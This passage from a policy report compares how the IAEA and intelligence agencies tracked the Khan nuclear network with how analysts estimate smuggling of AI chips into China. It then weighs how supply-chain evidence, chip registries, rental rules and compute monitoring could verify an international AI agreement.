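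Tarvainen led the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit, which the IAEA set up in November 2004 after the discovery of Libya's programme exposed the Khan network. The unit collects everything the IAEA has on procurement networks, investigates the known ones and looks for others. It also keeps records of old cases, which helps when a trader reappears years later.

In 2006 the IAEA began directly asking states and companies for information. It had approached about 20 states by the end of 2007, and several were providing details of exports they had refused and enquiries their companies had not answered. Participation is voluntary, and the agency keeps the information confidential.

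In 2009 the IAEA was still missing some of the most useful data. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other when they refuse an export, so that the buyer cannot simply try another country, but the agency did not regularly receive those notices. Its staff had proposed that the IAEA's governing board ask all member states for information on exports, refusals and enquiries. Sharing it would have been voluntary, but the committee considering the idea still could not agree on any recommendation.

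The analysts also use public records. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how they compare a state's declarations with national trade statistics and the UN's Comtrade database. They check quantities, dates, places and the names of buyers and sellers. They monitor trade in uranium and reactor parts regularly, and look at goods such as carbon fibre and pressure gauges case by case. If something does not match, the IAEA can question the state or send inspectors.

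This method works well for goods that have their own customs code, which maraging steel does not. It is also better at catching honest mistakes than smuggling, because a smuggler can give customs a false description. Analysts' best chance of finding a hidden programme is probably an enquiry or a refused export, but they depend on governments choosing to share that information.

### What intelligence agencies knew about Khan

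According to Tarvainen, the IAEA had picked up weak signs of secret nuclear work in Libya before December 2003 but did not know whether they were important. American and British intelligence knew far more. The table follows the chronology in the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005).

| Period | What Khan's network was doing | What American or British officials knew |
|---|---|---|
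| 1987–1989 | Started supplying Iran | The CIA received reports of this in 1989 |
| 1990s | Continued supplying Iran, and in 1997 agreed to equip Libya for about $100 million | Officials thought the link with Iran had lapsed |
| 2000 | Mass-produced centrifuge parts | They learned of the production, and of a customer that was probably Libya |
| Late 2001 to 2002 | Gave Libya plans for a warhead | By March 2002 they had located the network's base in Dubai and its production in Malaysia, but may not have known about the plans |
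| 2003 | Shipped more parts to Libya | In January Britain judged it too dangerous to let the network continue |

Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official until 2001, told the newspaper that the United States could have stopped the network, as it knew it, at any time. Officials argued over whether to act or keep watching until they understood the network better, and those who wanted to wait won. Intelligence agencies wanted to protect their sources. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

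Defenders of the delay say it gave the two governments enough evidence to shut Khan down and persuade Libya to disarm. Critics reply that Iran got centrifuge equipment in the meantime. The defenders also seem to have underestimated another harm from waiting, which was that the network noticed the surveillance and began destroying records in the summer of 2002.

The argument for waiting is stronger for Libya, which never had a working enrichment plant. The main failure with Iran was poor judgement. Officials had an early report of Khan's sales but assumed he was travelling mostly to buy things for Pakistan.

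The network's exposure began in August 2003, when British intelligence received a tip about a shipment from the Malaysian factory. American satellites tracked the shipment, and in October the authorities had the ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where they unloaded five crates of centrifuge parts. Libya had been talking to British and American intelligence since March, and US officials say the seizure finally persuaded its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to give up the weapons programme. Foreign teams arrived in January 2004 to dismantle about 500 tons of nuclear equipment from the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February.

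The five crates and the 500 tons are fairly representative of the record. The agencies detected the programme years before it could produce anything, but most of the goods still reached Libya.

### How investigators find smuggled chips

Illicit purchases of AI chips produce no early signal equivalent to an enquiry about centrifuge components, because a front company that wants Nvidia's products can look much like any other new cloud business. Investigators have had more success with evidence from later in the supply chain.

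Prosecutions provide the most detail, including names, dates and quantities. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that encrypted messages have revealed how some of the smuggling works. But few investigators work on these cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases. The US agency responsible for chip controls had about $55 million a year for all its export enforcement.

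Resale markets are unusually open, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and two can advertise the same chips. In the summer of 2024, reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 sellers. One seller told the New York Times that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

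Public tenders identify some of the final users. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers. Most of the buyers had ties to China's government and defence industry. Fifty-six chips provide a trivial amount of computing power, and C4ADS could count only chips named in the tender documents, so tenders are much more useful for identifying buyers than for estimating how much they buy.

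Financial records can also help reveal illicit purchases by companies. According to Chinese financing filings described in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The filings list the servers' owner as a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

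Customs officers occasionally stop a shipment before it arrives. In June 2026 Malaysia seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that the exporter had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026; the price is in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, declared as electric components. In both cases the exporter planned to send the servers on to another Asian destination. Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that Malaysia has required permits for such shipments since 2025 and that its government promised in November 2026 to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports.

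### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures

When one country exports to another, both should record roughly the same amount of trade, so a large difference can be a sign of smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

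There are several innocent reasons why such figures can differ:

- Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made, and exports by where they are going next. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
- Goods that only pass through a port or free-trade zone may not appear in that country's export figures.
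- The two customs offices may classify the same machine differently, for example as a complete server or as parts.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

Freight and timing could not plausibly explain a sixfold difference. Indirect sales could explain much more of it, because Malaysia makes servers. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese research firm, reports that Supermicro's new capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Some servers from Malaysia would have been legal to sell to China, including ordinary ones without AI chips and, until April 2025, those with Nvidia's H20.

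Broad customs categories make AI servers hard to identify in trade data. For example, TrendForce points out that Taiwan's public figures put cheap laptops and Nvidia's most expensive AI servers under the same heading. An analyst with only those figures can see that trade in computers has increased, but not what kind of computers were traded.

The Malaysian seizures nevertheless make smuggling a credible explanation for part of the gap. A smuggler who declares a server as "electric components" keeps it out of Malaysia's figures for server exports. China does not ban the chips, so the Chinese importer has less reason to lie, and the same server can appear correctly in China's figures.

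If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is an upper estimate for this gap only, since some of the gap is probably lawful trade. The shipment that Malaysia stopped in October was worth only about 0.4% of the gap. Investigators would need records of individual shipments, with makers and serial numbers, to find out how much of the rest was illicit.

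### Epoch AI's two estimates

Known cases are only part of the total, so analysts have to estimate the rest. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with two models, one based on how chips leave the lawful supply chain and the other on how many chips sellers inside China handle. Almost every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two results should be similar.

The diversion model starts with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that has become public.

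A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that rate. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents on the list, Megaspeed for 111,000, and ten smaller cases for about 30,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoint of each range and adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000. Epoch AI's central assumption that such reports are 80% accurate reduces this to about 153,000.

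estimated total = 153,000 ÷ detection rate

| Detection rate | Estimated total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full model draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input instead of using its middle value. The median estimate is about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The median detection rate is about 25%. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10 to 80%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. Using 60% instead of 80% mostly affects the low end of the estimate, raising the simplified total there from 190,000 to 260,000.

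A bigger problem is that nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a company that repeatedly smuggles chips can expose its earlier deals. That reasoning is sound, but tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to find out what they normally miss, and nobody has done anything similar with AI chips.

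The resale model multiplies the number of sellers by how much each one sells. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025. In the model, most sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with larger volumes allowed for the months when the US government restricted the H20, because the Financial Times reported that one seller handled almost $400 million worth in that period. Epoch AI then adds chips that never reach the open market, assuming that about 82% of chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

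Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion model because the court cases give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is still closer to the resale figure because both models include a small chance of very large totals, and averaging the draws pulls the median up.

Averaging the two models also narrows the range. That is justified if their errors are unrelated, but the models share some evidence. Several cases appear in both, and the Financial Times may have been describing some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty could therefore be wider than the published range. Epoch AI says the total is almost certainly above 300,000, even though its range starts at 290,000.

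### How the estimates compare

CNAS and ChinaTalk have published the main alternative estimates. CNAS modelled two routes for 2024. In one, shell companies buy small quantities of chips from resellers. In the other, front companies set up real cloud businesses and re-export some of their chips. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions where the original estimate gave only one of the two units.

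| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
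| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total through 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's because it includes about 23% more chips and the average chip is almost 20% more powerful. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk copied one year's estimate from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's method and several of its numbers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the same error would affect all three.

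A single new case can also change the results substantially. Adding the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's diversion model, a newly discovered case would add about four times its size to the total if the detection rate stayed at 25%. But each discovery also leaves less smuggling hidden, so analysts should reconsider the detection rate too.

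One development since April suggests a lower total, and another suggests a higher one. Nvidia now says that it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without the Megaspeed case, the simplified estimate at a 25% detection rate would fall from 610,000 to about 435,000. Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, cites a report by The Information that one broker helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. That figure comes from two people who know the broker, and some of the chips may already be in other estimates. If most are not, Epoch AI's list of known cases was missing almost as much as it contained.

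### Early warning and later reconstruction

A signal gives early warning if it arrives while a government can still stop the goods or prepare for their use. Reconstruction means working out afterwards what the buyer obtained. Epoch AI's 25% figure includes both because it counts every case that had become public by the time of the estimate, however late.

Early warning of centrifuge programmes has a mixed but useful record. Manufacturers spotted suspicious enquiries before they had sold anything, and American and British intelligence identified Libya as a probable customer more than three years before it gave up its programme. Officials lost a year over the valves, but Iran needed much longer than that to build and run a large plant. The worst failures included Iran in the 1990s, when officials misread the information they had, and the Soviet Union and China, which bought little or nothing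 abroad for their first centrifuges.

Early warning for AI chips has been much worse. The public learned of the alleged Supermicro scheme roughly two years after it began, though the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before then. But even a six-month delay would give a buyer time to install the chips and finish a 100-day training run. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. Sellers could have noticed this warning sign, the chip trade's closest equivalent to a watch list, at the time of the order.

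Chip investigators are better able to reconstruct what was missed, at least in total. They can use an open resale market, court documents and sales records for a standard product to estimate the amount smuggled to within a factor of five or six. There is no comparable estimate for centrifuge goods, because nobody knows how many purchases went unnoticed. But when nuclear investigators get access to a programme, they can learn much more about it. Libya handed over its equipment and documents, while most of the smuggled chips are in places that no outside inspector has visited. Even so, investigators could not rule out that Khan's network had other customers, because Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him and many of the records had been destroyed.

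The number of purchases helps to explain why investigators found so many centrifuge programmes while missing most of what those programmes bought. If each purchase has the same independent chance of detection, then:

chance of detecting at least one = 1 − (1 − chance per purchase)^number of purchases

If each purchase has a 1% chance of being detected, a programme that makes 300 purchases has a 95% chance of being detected at least once. A chip buyer who needs only three large orders would have a 58% chance of being detected, even if the chance per order were 25%. Real purchases are not independent, since a good front company can hide many of them and a careless trader can expose them all. The calculation also does not account for timing, and much of the evidence behind the 25% appeared only after the chips had been delivered.

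## Using supply-chain evidence to verify an AI agreement

Export controls limit what a country's companies may sell abroad, whereas an agreement on AI development would limit the countries that signed it. Each signatory would have to let the others check its compliance. The main parties would probably be the United States and China, which already lawfully own millions of AI chips and have companies that design them.

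### How an agreement differs from export control

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral checks, such as satellite images and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which a state helps to demonstrate its own compliance. American investigators looking for smuggled chips in China have to work unilaterally, because China has no duty to let them in. An agreement could open factories, data centres and company records to inspectors. Harack and colleagues think AI agreements need this access because outsiders can see roughly how much a country is investing in computing and power but cannot reliably tell what its computers are doing.

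The inspectors would face a stronger opponent than the private traders who make up most known chip smugglers. A government that broke an agreement could falsify customs records and order companies to lie. Scher and Thiergart assume that such a government might spend billions of dollars on its secret project and potentially billions more on defeating the checks.

Some of today's evidence would also disappear. Chinese sellers advertise restricted Nvidia chips because selling them is legal in China. If China accepted limits, it would presumably ban undeclared sales, and researchers could no longer count the advertisements. Epoch AI's estimated 25% detection rate for smuggling is therefore a poor guide to the rate under an agreement, which could be higher or lower.

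Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. The example run of 10^26 operations would take 100 days on 29,000 H100s. To make it take 100 times as long, or about 27 years, inspectors would have to ensure that the cheating party had no more than 290 hidden H100s. It's hard to imagine a national stock count that precise. Scher and Thiergart accept that weaker checks would still be useful, especially in combination.

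### Why the opening declaration is the hardest to verify

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but they would have no such record of chips made before the agreement. The inventory balance starts from that existing stock, so an agreement would depend on what each party declared about chips that companies had bought, resold, moved and scrapped over several years.

Outside estimates show how much computing a country could hide with a false declaration. The table breaks down ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing available to China, in H100-equivalents, and compares the width of each range with the example cluster of 29,000.

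| Source of computing | Central estimate | 90% range | Width of the range in example clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 6 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 40 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 19 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 41 |

ChinaTalk's most confident estimate is for lawful purchases, and even that has a range as large as six clusters combined. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models needed and also got about 2.8 million. The match makes the total more believable, but it does not help anyone find a cluster that is 1% of it.

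A declared total could look right and still be false, so a useful declaration would have to list individual chips. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI computing capacity as 1.59 million petaFLOPS (each a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but the gap of 200,000 is enough to fill about seven of the example clusters. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only about 800,000 H100s.

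Smuggled chips would cause the most trouble. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that OpenAI's computing drew in 2025, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's central estimate for a year earlier. The Chinese government may not know where all these chips are, and owners who bought them through front companies have reason to keep quiet. The government could therefore submit an incomplete declaration in good faith. A grace period for late declarations would help inspectors tell nervous owners from a government hiding a cluster.

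A dishonest party could also explain missing chips by claiming that they had failed. ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't account for failed chips. If 5% of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China had burned out before the agreement began, that would be 90,000, and a party could claim that the chips in three example clusters were among them.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to check states' accounts of their past production, but with better evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, all in 1990, but the IAEA's analysis of samples from the site indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions. When South Africa opened its former weapons programme to the agency, inspectors compared its declared uranium with years of plant operating records. For chips, inspectors would have the manufacturers' sales records, but no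 chemical trace that could expose a false history.

The problem of chips already sold shrinks with time. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are probably only about 40% of the total sold by the end of 2026, and most will wear out within three to six years. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking chips before there is any agreement, for example by following the resale of H100s. They also suggest tax breaks for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres, where inspectors could count them more easily.

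### What the published proposals would require

Scher and Thiergart's simpler plan uses methods that already exist:

1. Each country declares the data centres that hold its AI chips and keeps a registry of the chips.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips.
3. If chips could leave and return between visits, cameras and perimeter controls watch them continuously.
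4. Inspectors monitor the factories that make the most advanced chips, of which there are fewer than 20, and follow each new chip to its data centre.
5. Governments jointly restrict exports of chipmaking tools, so that fewer countries can make AI chips and fewer have to accept inspections.

China would have to join the export restrictions, or Huawei could supply countries that American companies had refused. Scher and Thiergart also warn that tighter controls could speed up China's own chip production, which would make the factories harder to monitor.

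Their more technical plan relies on chips that can prove their own location. They expected secure versions to take at least two years to develop, and more than another year to make up a large share of the world's stock. A quicker option is to seal an existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor, which might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. But fitting the case requires physical access to the chip, so this would not help with chips an owner had not declared.

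Harack and colleagues focus instead on how to check what the chips are doing without exposing company or military secrets. In one of their schemes, the parties would put simple verification devices in ordinary data centres and build another data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. They could use the trusted site for computations that neither wanted the other to see. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify limits on data-centre computing, but expect them to be able to after five years of serious effort. They doubt that states could verify detailed rules for AI weapons even then.

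### Why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips

Investigators searching for secret data centres would have to find small sites in a very large industry. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 data-centre facilities in China, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. The example cluster would need about 32 megawatts, or 0.13% of that. Earlier published estimates of China's total capacity differed by a factor of 15, so investigators could not look for the cluster by subtracting the capacity of known sites from a national total.

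If the party split the cluster into sites of 5,000 chips, each site would use only about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site with the same capacity built two years later would need about 40% as much power.

Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI. By a 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would spend much of their time in ones that don't run AI, including some that run classified government networks. If they traced the chips instead, they would have fewer buildings to search and would see fewer secrets.

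Satellite images are still useful for finding very large sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) combines them with Huawei's own documents to study a campus with up to 286 megawatts of AI computing equipment. But that campus is about nine times the size of the example cluster, and nobody was trying to hide it. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres may work for sites of more than 50,000 chips, and recommend using both methods.

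The case for tracking AI chips is convincing for chips made after monitoring begins, but much weaker for those already in circulation, because a chip missing from the registry is easy to hide among other computers. The only way to find these chips may be to look for buildings, power connections and employees willing to talk.

### Training on rented chips

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting them from a cloud company, sending over its software and data, and downloading the finished model. The chips stay where the registry lists them, so even a perfect record of their owners and locations would show nothing unusual.

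Chinese companies already depend heavily on renting chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. This is evidence that rented foreign chips can support large training runs, which ChinaTalk doubted. Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips in the United States, but prefer other countries because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily on US soil.

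ChinaTalk calls its figure for rented chips the least certain part of its estimate. It had to guess the size of several large projects, including a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, and multiply the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The four big American cloud companies would not say how much of their computing served Chinese customers. *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports a similar estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute attributes about 24% of Chinese AI computing to chips rented abroad and 22% to smuggled ones. It expected that, if earlier trends had continued, rented computing would have grown from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

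Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a US licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Centres that already had them had 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

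"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). With a TPP of about 15,800 per H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete the example run, so the threshold is low enough to matter. A customer could try to rent from 39 data centres and stay just below the limit at each. But according to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the computing at data centres that share work and data over a network. This might well cover sites that were training one model together, if officials knew that they were doing so.

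The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the company receiving them is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there too high.

A week before the rule took effect, Chinese AI companies were already trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). 정 describes press reports that Nvidia later told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The day after the rule took effect, the Emirati company DAMAC, which had reportedly supplied computing to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Enforcement may be limited at first, since the United States expected to have only 20 export control officers abroad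 by the end of 2026, up from eight in 2025.

The rule may be most useful to an agreement because it requires data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. Inspectors would need the same information, along with records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. They would also need it from data centres in the United States, which the rule probably does not cover because it is aimed at foreign ones.

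### What a customer takes away

Countries can rent enrichment too. A power company sends uranium to an enrichment plant abroad, pays per separative work unit (SWU), and receives enriched uranium for reactor fuel in steel cylinders. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and measure how enriched the uranium is. A customer that wanted weapon-grade uranium would have to order a level of enrichment that no ordinary reactor needs, and then get the material across a border.

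A trained model is a file that the customer can copy as often as it likes. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 13 minutes. Inspectors who seized a shipment of enriched uranium would deprive the customer of it, but seizing the chips would achieve very little once the customer had moved the model elsewhere.

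Limits on outgoing data would slow copying. At 1 megabit per second, transferring the same model out of the data centre would take about three months, long enough for an inspector to notice. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping advanced models in a few well-guarded places for this reason, though they think security strong enough to stop the most capable governments could take many years to develop.

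### Five routes to 29,000 H100s

Suppose a party to an agreement secretly wants the computing power of 29,000 H100s for 100 days. It could get that computing power in at least five ways.

| Route | Supply-chain evidence that could reveal it | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave old chips off the opening declaration | Manufacturers' past sales records, resale and customs records | Whistleblowers, intelligence, unexplained power use |
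| Divert new chips | Factory counts that do not match deliveries and the registry | Inspection of individual chips, signed location checks |
| Make chips secretly | Unexplained orders for memory, tools or spare parts | Inspectors inside existing chip factories |
| Rent chips abroad | Almost none, beyond a little-known cloud company with a very large order | Customer, ownership and payment records, logs of chip use |
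| Misuse declared chips | None | Checks on what the chips are computing |

A country equipping a hidden site would probably do best to use old chips if it has many of them, especially smuggled ones. The manufacturer's records for smuggled chips often end at a front company in a third country, so somebody who has worked at the site may be a more useful source than any document. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well because they have a strong record in other fields.

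If factory monitoring worked, diverting new chips would be the riskiest way for a party to evade the agreement. It would have to remove about 160 full racks of B200s that had been counted at the factory and were on the way to the data centre due to receive them. Supplier and buyer records check each other well when the two companies are in rival countries. When Huawei sells to another Chinese company, both answer to the same government, so inspectors would need their own count at the factory.

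Scher and Thiergart thought that tracking EUV machines and other critical goods could probably prevent secret chip production for years. That may be too optimistic for China, whose existing factories could use older machines to make the cluster's processors within days, without placing an unusual order for tools. Inspectors would have to watch the known factories continuously and compare the wafers going in with the chips coming out.

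Renting chips is hard to detect and also costs less than buying them. The party needs about 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, while buying 29,000 H100s at their 2025 price would cost about $750 million. The payments could still expose the scheme, especially if a company with no obvious income made them.

Misusing declared chips leaves no trace in the supply chain because the party does not buy, move or hide anything. The forbidden run would take 2.9 million chip-days, which is only 0.8% of the 365 million available each year to a country with a million declared H100s. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2% of the work those chips did that year. With 10 million chips, they would have to account for more than 99.9%.

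Scher and Thiergart propose several ways to account for that work. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs on trusted computers and check whether the results match. They could also divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a group that answers users' questions mainly sends out text. Slow external connections would therefore make large training runs impractical but leave most services working. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though better methods of training over slow connections could make it less effective.

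### The dispute over the nuclear model

In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI development could become about as manageable as nuclear verification has been. The argument covers AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. It also depends on governments starting early to develop affordable ways to check how chips are used without exposing secrets, and to set up an initial inspection system that they could expand quickly when they had the political will.

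Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American researchers who study military technology, argued in 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for governing AI. In their view, AI is a general-purpose technology with many civil uses, and software spreads far more easily than nuclear material.

The best answer to the objection that AI has civil uses is that nuclear technology has them too. The IAEA tracks the uranium and plutonium that a weapon would require, without trying to stop countries from generating electricity. Inspectors could track AI chips in the same way under an AI agreement, because software cannot train a large model without them. But this answer holds only while dangerous models need a lot of chips, and better training methods keep reducing the number needed.

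The strongest objection to Baker is that no test of an AI chip shows whether it was used for a forbidden training run last month, whereas an inspector can test a uranium sample and learn whether it is suitable for a reactor or a bomb. The assessment by Harack and colleagues supports this objection for now. It supports Baker in the longer term, because their five-year forecast allows for rapid improvements in training methods and for developers who split a run across many small sites.

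Baker's conclusion is therefore a plausible forecast of what governments could achieve, but it does not describe what they can do now. The nuclear record is also a modest standard, since the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites before 1991 and missed its secret weapons programme. Building an enrichment plant had taken Iraq years, so it still had no bomb when the Gulf War exposed the programme. A party that already owned the chips could finish the example run in 100 days, so inspectors who made the same mistake would have much less time to correct it.
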